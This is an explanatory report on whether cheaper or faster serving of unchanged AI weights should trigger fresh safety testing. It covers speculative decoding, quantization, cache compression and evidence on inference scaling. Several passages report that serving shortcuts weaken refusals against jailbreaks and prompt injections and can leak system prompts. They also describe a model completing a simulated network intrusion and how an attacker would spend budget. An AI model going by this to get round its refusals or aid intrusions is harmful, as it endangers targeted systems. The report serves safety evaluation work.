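# When cheaper and faster serving of unchanged weights should trigger fresh safety evaluation

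## What changes when the same model becomes cheaper or faster to run?

Developers of large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and again when they bring out a new version. Between versions the model stays the same, but it can become cheaper to use or answer faster, or new software can let it work on a problem for longer. It is an open question in AI governance whether such changes should oblige the developer to test the model again.

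### The terms and an example

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Inference is running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this requires. Serving means running the model for users, and it includes the hardware, software, settings and price. The model processes and generates text as tokens, which are word pieces, and developers usually charge by the million tokens.

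Suppose a developer releases a model in January at $10 per million tokens. (Real prices differ for input and output, but a single rate keeps the arithmetic simple.) Before the release, its safety team ran a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The model had to break into a server through a flaw in the server's software. The team gave the model a scaffold, which is software that provides tools, memory, retries and helper agents, and spent some weeks improving the scaffold and the prompts. Evaluators call this work elicitation because it aims to draw out the model's best performance. The team also set a token budget, which capped the text the model could process at 10 million tokens, or $100, per attempt. The model broke in once in 50 attempts.

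The developer's policy requires stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The model's 2% success rate fell short of that threshold, so the developer released it with ordinary safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring, rate limits and rules about who gets access.

In September the developer cuts the price to $1 per million tokens without changing the weights. The tested budget, which is the largest budget per task that the evaluation covered, is still 10 million tokens. But the affordable budget, which is what a given user or attacker can buy at the current price, has grown tenfold. An attacker with $100 could buy 10 million tokens in January and can now buy 100 million.

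In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), the announcement on the company's developer forum, attributed the cut to better serving software and described the result as "Same exact model—just cheaper." Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, confirmed that the weights were the same and added that OpenAI would have given a changed model a new name (quoted in Willison, 2025).

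### Changes that leave the weights alone

A price cut is the easiest of these changes for outsiders to see. Faster hardware or software is harder to see because a developer doesn't have to announce it. The Information's podcast episode *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (June 2026) reported that internal optimizations at OpenAI had cut the cost of running its models by more than half. Lower costs don't always lead to lower prices, because a developer can instead keep the savings or give customers more computation for the same money.

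Under that third option, the developer can also raise rate limits (the caps on how much a customer may send in a given time), lengthen the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), or have the model reason for longer by default. After any of these changes, a subscriber on a flat monthly fee would pay the same price but could use more inference compute than before.

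The remaining change is a better scaffold, which the developer may have no part in, since anyone with access to a model can write software around it. Developers of open-weight models may likewise have no part in how their models are served, because they publish the weights for other companies to host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of such hosts, found that the same model's context window and speed varied by host. The study treats context length as a special case because a long job either fits in the window or it doesn't.

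### Four routes from serving to risk

The first route is to do more work per task. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, tend to do better the more computation they use. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. By that rule, an attacker who used all of the September price cut for longer reasoning would get roughly the performance of a model with five times the training compute (10 to the power 0.7) at the old budget. The rule is only a loose guide because, according to the essay, the gain depends heavily on the task, and many methods reach a plateau beyond which extra computation adds nothing. The gain is largest for tasks where a solution is easy to check or that take people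 a long time.

The second route is to make more attempts. The attacker can now spend $100 on ten attempts at the tested length instead of one attempt ten times as long. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 2% to about 18%. An evaluator can calculate this from the January results without running the model again. The evaluator can't do the same for the first route, because runs of 10 million tokens don't directly show what the model would do with 100 million.

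Third, more people can afford a harmful use, even if the model's best performance is unchanged. Someone with $10 could not pay for one full attempt in January but can in September. Forethought observed that once answers improve with computation, users with more money can buy better ones, and a price cut lets users with less money buy them too.

The fourth route is through agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, which may come to run faster or in larger numbers. Forethought calculated that if each task needs a hundred times the inference compute, a fixed stock of chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. By the same arithmetic, serving software that needs a tenth of the computation per task lets the same chips run ten times as many agents. A price cut that comes out of the developer's profit margin frees no chips, so it does not directly increase the number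 of agents they can run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

The changes do not correspond one-to-one with the routes. Faster serving at an unchanged price matters mostly for the fourth route, and for the second when time rather than money limits the number of attempts. A better scaffold may improve the model's performance on each task without changing price or speed. A single attacker also has to divide the savings, because the same $100 cannot buy both a longer attempt and ten separate attempts of the old length.

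### How fast prices fall

The most widely quoted figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The full analysis is in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

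An earlier estimate had a far wider range. In a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls 9-fold to 900-fold per year, but was unsure whether such a rapid decline would last.

These figures track the cost of a fixed level of capability, which different models supply over time. In Roodman and Bye's leading example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in under 18 months. Those models have different weights, and a developer that tests each new release would have tested GPT-5.6 Luna anyway. The relevant price for re-testing unchanged weights is that of a single model over its life, which has changed quite differently.

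Two studies from late 2026 compared price changes for the same model with price changes for the same level of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) did this for January 2025 to July 2026, using one index that follows each model's own posted price and another that holds capability constant by statistical adjustment. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) made a similar comparison for February 2024 to October 2026, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models.

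| Study | What stays fixed | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, cheapest model that reaches it | 13-fold fall (92%) |
| Cottier | Benchmark score | 9- to 900-fold fall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability, across models on sale | 71% fall |
| Zhu | Capability, across models on sale | about 40% fall |
| Zhang and colleagues | The weights | 14% fall; 11% rise if weighted by use |
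| Zhu | The weights | about 7% fall |

The gap between the top and the middle of the table is partly due to method. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that will do the job, while the two later studies average over the market. An attacker free to choose among models would also look for the cheapest. The drop from the middle rows to the bottom ones has an economic cause. Both later studies find that capability gets cheaper because new models offer more of it for similar money, while the models already on sale mostly keep their prices.

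An average price fall of 7% or 14% a year is a poor guide to any particular model, because it is compatible with both long periods of no change and occasional fivefold cuts like o3's. Over their time on the marketplace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list price never changed, GPT-4o's changed once, Gemini 1.5 Pro's twice and DeepSeek V3's five times. Prices that do change can rise or fall sharply. DeepSeek V4 Pro became about 75% cheaper at the start of June 2026, and three months later its price rose to about 3.6 times the reduced level, close to where it had started. Gemini 2.5 Flash more than tripled in price in July 2025, after a promotional launch.

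Zhu points out that buyers can also pay less than the list price through discounts for batch jobs, repeated prompts, advance commitments and large enterprise contracts. The public record does not show how those discounts have changed.

Open-weight models have no single price. Across 43 such models, Zhang and colleagues found that the developer charged a median of 3.7 times as much as the cheapest outside host. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same test questions to competing hosts of six open models. Prices for the same model differed by up to 8.8 times and response times by up to 68 times. The largest price difference was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A customer who switched from its most expensive host to its cheapest would get nearly the tenfold price cut in the example within an afternoon, without anyone announcing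 a change. The spread was not temporary, as posted prices stayed mostly stable over the 43 days of the study.

The same measurements show that lower price and higher speed are separate changes that often conflict. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price barely predicted accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on math problems ranged from 56% to 85% across hosts, so they may not all have been serving the same model.

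### When a result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes current practice, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it, and the evaluation remains valid until the next update to the weights. The essay is about future models that keep learning from their users, which would break this sequence by changing the weights. It assumes that the original evaluation of a frozen model remains valid.

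That holds for the measurement itself, since the model in the example will always have broken into the server in 2% of attempts with 10 million tokens and that scaffold. But to make its decision, the developer also had to judge from those attempts what people could realistically do with the model once it was on sale, and that judgment depended on the January price, speed and tools. Forethought saw the same difficulty in rules that select models by training compute. Such a rule "aims to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and regulators who also wanted to count inference compute would have to look at how people use the model.

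Not every change in the conditions undermines the step. If the safety team had tested with 100 million tokens in January, the test would have covered the longer attempt that an attacker with $100 could afford in September after the price cut. A developer also could not sensibly re-test at every change. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices change in 3.5% of the weeks a version is on sale, or nearly twice a year for each version, and many of those changes are increases. Cottier estimated that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. A workable rule needs a trigger, a stated event or measurement that requires the developer to assess a released model again. The trigger has to separate the changes that take users beyond what the evaluation covered from the many that do not.

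## Is it still the same model after the serving software changes?

The developer's January result, one break-in in 50 attempts, still applies to the model in September only if the cheaper serving software gives the same outputs as the old software. Some speed-ups provably preserve the model's output probabilities. Others approximate the original calculation, and their effect on refusals or dangerous abilities can only be found by measuring it.

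### Speculative decoding

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. At each step the chip has to read the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, so checking several proposed tokens in one pass takes about as long as generating one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, turned this spare capacity into a faster way of generating text:

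1. A small draft model writes several tokens ahead.
2. The large model, called the target, computes in a single pass the probability it would have given each of those tokens.
3. The software goes through the draft in order. If the target gives a token at least as much probability as the draft model did, the token stays. Otherwise it stays with probability p/q, where p is the target's probability and q the draft model's.
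4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to the shortfall p − q. If every token stays, the target adds one more.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The target model would choose "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%, while the draft model would choose them 60% and 40% of the time. The software always keeps a drafted "Sorry", which accounts for 60% of replies. It keeps a drafted "Sure" a quarter of the time (0.1/0.4), which accounts for another 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it replaces "Sure" with "Sorry", the only token the draft model chooses less often than the target would. The replies therefore begin with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%, exactly as they would if the target model ran alone.

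The same holds for any number of tokens. A token is output as an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), because the total chance of a rejection equals the total shortfall. These probabilities add up to p, so a poor draft model slows generation but does not change the output distribution. If the target accepts each drafted token with 80% probability and the draft is five tokens long, one pass yields 3.7 tokens on average. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on a 70-billion-parameter model and said the method preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics", meaning up to rounding error.

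Even small changes to the procedure break the guarantee. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from the target's ordinary probabilities instead of from the shortfall, which would raise "Sure" from 10% to 13% in the example. Other versions accept more drafted tokens to gain speed. Adding 0.25 to the acceptance probability p/q would double "Sure" to 20%.

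Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six of these relaxed methods on two pairs of models, each with an 8-billion-parameter target and a draft model of about a billion parameters or fewer. On average, the target kept 81% to 93% of its advantage over the draft model on coding and math problems, but only 68% to 78% on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in material the model reads). They traced the difference to the first few tokens of a reply, which largely determine whether the model refuses. A stricter check on those tokens cut attack success by up to 92% and kept nearly all of the speed. The averages cover settings from cautious to aggressive, so a provider with a cautious setting would lose less. Mainstream serving software supports relaxed versions, so a provider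 that announces "speculative decoding" may have changed the model's outputs.

### Quantization

Quantization stores the weights, and often the intermediate results, with fewer bits. In the simplest method, software divides each group of weights by a scale factor and rounds every result to the nearest value the smaller format can hold. Most of the rounded numbers differ slightly from the originals. A developer that quantizes a released model is therefore no longer serving strictly unchanged weights, even without further training. OpenAI's safety policy addresses quantized models partly for that reason.

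Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that takes up 934 GiB at 16 bits, 469 GiB at 8 bits and about 274 GiB in a mostly 4-bit version. In one serving test, the 4-bit version produced six times as much text per chip as the original at the same speed for each user. Its scores on 22 benchmarks fell by less than half a point on average, and its refusal rate barely changed.

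Smaller models have fared worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantized versions of six models of up to about 7 billion parameters with their originals. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points even though output quality improved or stayed within two points of the original. The largest fall was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score had risen. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a smaller effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

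| Study | Model | Format | Change in safety behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Beam, 501 billion parameters | 8-bit | Refusals up 0.8 points |
| Reflection AI | Beam | 4-bit, expert layers only | Refusals down 0.4 points |
| Kadadekar | Six models, up to about 7 billion | 8-, 6- and 5-bit (GGUF) | Refusals moved less than 3 points |
| Kadadekar | The same models | 4-bit (AWQ and GPTQ) | Refusals down 12 to 68 points in 7 of 11 versions, with quality intact |
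| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 8-bit | Compliance with unsafe requests down 1.3 points, with deceptive requests up 4.3 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | Compliance with unsafe requests up 4.3 points, with deceptive requests up 11 |

Some of these differences are uncertain. Agnihotri and colleagues used 300 prompts per test, so chance could explain a shift of 4 points but probably not one of 11. They also found that a still smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, complied with unsafe requests 21 points more often at 4 bits, but 42% of its replies had become repetitive nonsense, which is hard to count as help. Beam is about 70 times the size of the largest models Kadadekar tested, and Reflection AI kept the layers outside the experts at 16 bits in the 4-bit version. Either could explain why Beam's refusals held up. That result also comes from the developer's own test suite.

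*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more, so quantization doesn't always weaken refusals. On this evidence, 8-bit versions have mostly stayed close to the original, but a 4-bit version needs its own safety test because neither its benchmark scores nor its bit count predicts the result.

### Smaller caches and skipped steps

A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in an attention cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and serving software can shrink it by rounding entries or dropping those that seem unimportant. The weights stay the same, but the model then works from an incomplete record of its instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that some instructions lose their effect faster than others under compression. A model with a compressed cache could reveal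 its confidential system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to users who had not tried to trick it. There is little evidence on how compression affects refusals because, according to *AnchorKV* (2026), developers of these methods have tested them almost exclusively for accuracy.

Other methods spend less computation on tokens that seem easy. Leviathan and colleagues noted that these methods don't keep outputs identical and usually require changing the architecture and retraining, which produces a new model.

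### Bugs and server load

A serving change can alter a model's behavior even when engineers don't intend it to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs that had degraded answers from its Claude models since early August. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one.

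Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores barely changed. After user complaints led to the investigation, Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and began work on more sensitive tests. The postmortem covers the quality of answers and gives no figures for refusals.

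Server load can also change an answer without any bug. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the chosen token when two candidates are nearly tied. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model set to always choose the most probable token, and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched, but that software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. *Understanding and Mitigating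 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips can also change answers, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought.

Refusals seldom depend on such differences. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three small models at different batch sizes. Automated scoring flagged many changes, but a manual review of 63 candidates confirmed only 17, or about 0.16% of the full set. In a wider test of 15 models, 159 answers switched from compliance to refusal and 81 switched the other way. These batch effects are far smaller than the worst quantization losses, but they mean that even an unchanged setup will not reproduce exactly the same answers.

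### The o3 re-test

When OpenAI cut the price of o3 in June 2025, it said the model was the same. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI, re-tested o3 and reported no difference in performance. The Decoder reported that before the cut, o3 had scored 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium on the first version of the benchmark, and under 3% on the harder second version. The scores of 76% and 88% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* are for o3-preview, an earlier and different model, so comparing them with o3's results after the price cut would wrongly suggest a decline.

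The re-test is good evidence against a large loss of reasoning ability but weaker evidence against a small one. On a test of 100 puzzles, two independent runs of a model that scores 53% could differ by up to 14 points by chance, and a score under 3% can barely fall. Grid puzzles also contain nothing to refuse, and Kadadekar's results for quantized models show that refusals can collapse while quality holds. Only repeating the safety tests would have shown whether o3's safety behavior had changed.

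### A cheap equivalence check

A developer can send the same prompts to the old and new serving setups and test whether the outputs differ by more than chance. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard two-sample problem. The tester measures the distance between the two sets of answers, then shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times, measuring again after each shuffle, to see how large a distance chance alone produces. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the setups differ.

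Outsiders who see only a model's output text have limited ability to tell whether the model has changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a text-based test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often at a rate barely above the 5% expected from false alarms. Differences between honest hosts of the same model could also make the test's results misleading.

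Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to tokens is a better test than comparing the text it produces. Reflection AI ran its original and 4-bit models over 2.1 million tokens of agent transcripts and found that they agreed on the most probable next token 96.8% of the time. Comparing probabilities ranked four quantization methods more reliably than benchmarks did, whose scores varied by up to 3.2 points from noise. But agreement on coding work is weak evidence about refusals. For a safety check, the developer would also need to use harmful prompts and look closely at the opening tokens, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the damage.

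The more prompts such a check uses, the smaller the change it can detect. For a model that refuses 89% of harmful requests, 300 prompts per setup would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, at a 5% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 prompts, the detectable change falls to 4 points, and with 10,000 to just over 1. Comparing results prompt by prompt can detect smaller changes when most outcomes match. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that two setups are equivalent. To show that, the developer has to decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Kadadekar found no overall effect on refusals from other users' requests in the same batch, but the test couldn't rule out an effect of up to 4.7 points.

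Refusal checks are cheap because each answer is short, but long tasks with rare successes cost more to test. To detect a rise in the break-in rate from January's 2% to 4%, the developer would need about 1,100 attempts on each setup, which would cost roughly $110,000 at the January price and $11,000 at the September price.

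## How much more can the same weights do with a larger budget?

Suppose the equivalence check finds no difference, so the September service runs the same model the developer tested in January. The attacker with $100 can now give the model ten times the tested budget on a single attempt. Researchers have measured the effect of such increases, mostly in cybersecurity, software and mathematics. The larger budget adds almost nothing on some tasks, but on others the model succeeds only with it.

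### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget. The score may be the success rate on one task or the share of many tasks the model completes, and the budget may be measured in tokens, dollars or hours. The January evaluation gives one point on such a curve, 2% at 10 million tokens.

Testing at one budget is enough if larger budgets would not raise the score. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, considers a fixed-budget score sufficient for most purposes when scores reliably level off at a fairly low budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, some runs failed only because they ran out of tokens, and the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

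A larger budget used for one long run gives the agent time to explore, notice a mistake and go back. Splitting it into several shorter runs doesn't help with a task that takes 30 million tokens if each run stops at 10 million. With several runs, someone also has to recognize which one succeeded, which is easy for a break-in but harder for a piece of advice.

Evaluators often draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget from one set of long runs, by noting how many tokens each run used before it first succeeded. A run that succeeded after 6 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 5 million and a success at 10 million. METR points out that this gives the same results as separate tests at each budget only if the agent doesn't plan around its limit the way a person might, by starting a job differently when given a week rather than a day.

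### The first cyber results

For years, a larger budget made little difference to results in cyber evaluations. Many models lost track of their work or could not recover from a failure, so extra tokens mostly added cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular found that this was changing in models released from November 2025. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), each ran part of its private set of cyber tasks on older and newer models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. AISI also used compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can continue past its context window. Irregular used a similar method.

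The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's later work describes a suite of 71 such tasks, and 8% of a suite that size would be about six.

Average success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 18 points for every tenfold increase. A tenfold price cut would let users of that model gain about 18 points for the same money, and they would need another tenfold cut to gain 18 more.

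The study had too few runs to pin down exact success rates, and it could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

AISI has tested this furthest with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and that its average progress was still rising at that limit. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the same budget would probably achieve less against a well-defended company.

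### Results outside cybersecurity

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether other fields show the same pattern. The June paper, also from AISI, covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In its main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the software told the model after every submission whether the answer was right or how many points it had earned. In the other, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, the model could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. For the two cyber benchmarks, the paper reused AISI's earlier data.

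For each of the five benchmarks, the table compares the usual budget with the largest budget in the study. Where published practice varies, the usual budget is the top of the range. Dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew gives the points gained per tenfold increase, the relevant figure for a tenfold price cut.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
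|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

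TerminalBench's gain looks small because the budget rose by only a third. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, although a rate calculated from such a narrow range is rough. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the margin of error is almost as large as the gain. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench barely changed.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, gives a much larger figure for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. Published evaluations allow anywhere from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, so much of the 25% lies within budgets that some evaluators already use. A developer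 that stopped at 1 million tokens would miss most of it. Readers often can't tell how large a budget a test allowed, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

The paper also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where the model works with tools in a computing environment. On those, splitting began to help only at totals of roughly 5 to 30 million tokens, because below that each of the ten runs was too short to make progress. Breaking into a computer system resembles this kind of work, which suggests that an attacker with a small budget should put any savings into a longer run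 first. However, the paper did not make this comparison for cyber tasks.

### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, then compared that token count with the time a skilled person would need. The token count grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore stops long tasks midway, even when it is more than short tasks need.

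AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are useful only as orders of magnitude, because they grow faster than in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1). An hour is only 60 times as long as a minute. A more concrete rate comes from The Last Ones, which represents 20 hours of human work. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. In strict proportion, 2.5 million tokens would cover tasks of up to an hour and 40 minutes, the January test's 10 million nearly 7 hours, and 100 million about 67 hours. This rate is uncertain because it comes from one task and the scatter around AISI's trend is wide.

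Still, the shortest of those figures is close to what AISI measured. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's self-contained cyber tasks, the most capable models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold while the budget grew twentyfold, so running out of tokens was probably not the only reason models failed long tasks.

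The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. According to the same post, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The low cap makes models comparable over time but understates what each can do.

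Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI work uses more compute than before. Models are taking on larger tasks, and they may also be using more compute on a task of a given size. The power law concerns task size, and it implies that a larger budget matters most for tasks the old budget cut short. A test at 10 million tokens is probably enough to show whether a model can do a harmful task that takes an expert two hours, but it shows little about whether the model can do one that takes weeks.

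Few evaluations reach tasks of that length. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, models rewrite entire programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its version failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, so they would have recorded a failure on the toolkit. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

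The programs are public, so models may have seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and concluded that it did not dominate the results, but could not rule out that it helped. A large budget also did not guarantee success. When Stewart reported the results in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the best solve rate, at 56%.

### Why newer models gain more

Extra tokens help little once a model is stuck. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's cyber horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the gap between newer and older models widened as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues attributed the improvement between generations mainly to newer models solving tasks that older ones could not (on all six benchmarks in that analysis) and solving tasks more consistently from run to run (on five). Newer models also used fewer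 tokens per solved task on four of the six, but this contributed less.

Training may explain part of this. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes some models that improve with more compute only up to the most they used per task in training, and others that keep improving beyond it. Tillman believes the second kind is more recent and makes dangerous-capability evaluation much harder. After a price cut, users could run such a model for longer on a task than it ever ran in training.

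Newer models do not always gain more from a larger budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little or no trend on the other three benchmarks. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

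A developer therefore can't safely use an older model's curve to predict how a new one will respond to a larger budget. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined whether short runs could substitute for long ones. Fits to 20 runs that were stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. They were much less useful for tasks that only the new model could solve, which are the tasks a safety team most needs to know about.

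Their work also shows why an average curve is a poor guide to a single task. The average over many tasks rises smoothly, but the model tends to succeed at each task within a fairly narrow range of token counts specific to that task, so the curve for a single task is closer to an S. The 2% success rate in January could rise steeply just beyond 10 million tokens, or it could already be close to the most the model will ever manage.

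How the failed runs ended suggests whether a larger budget would help. In the AISI paper, at least 92% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, with tokens left over. On TerminalBench, more than a third ran out of tokens. A larger budget would probably raise the success rate if most of the developer's 49 failed break-ins were still making progress when they hit the limit, but more tokens alone probably would not help if the model was repeating itself.

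### Where extra tokens stop helping

All six models' HealthBench scores leveled off within the benchmark's usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger barely changed them. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The MirrorCode results fit this explanation, because Epoch AI lets the agent run its program against a set of visible tests any number of times. But McFadyen and colleagues mention that HealthBench scores may instead have leveled off because the models lack the medical knowledge, the automated grader doesn't register further improvement, or the scaffold doesn't suit the task.

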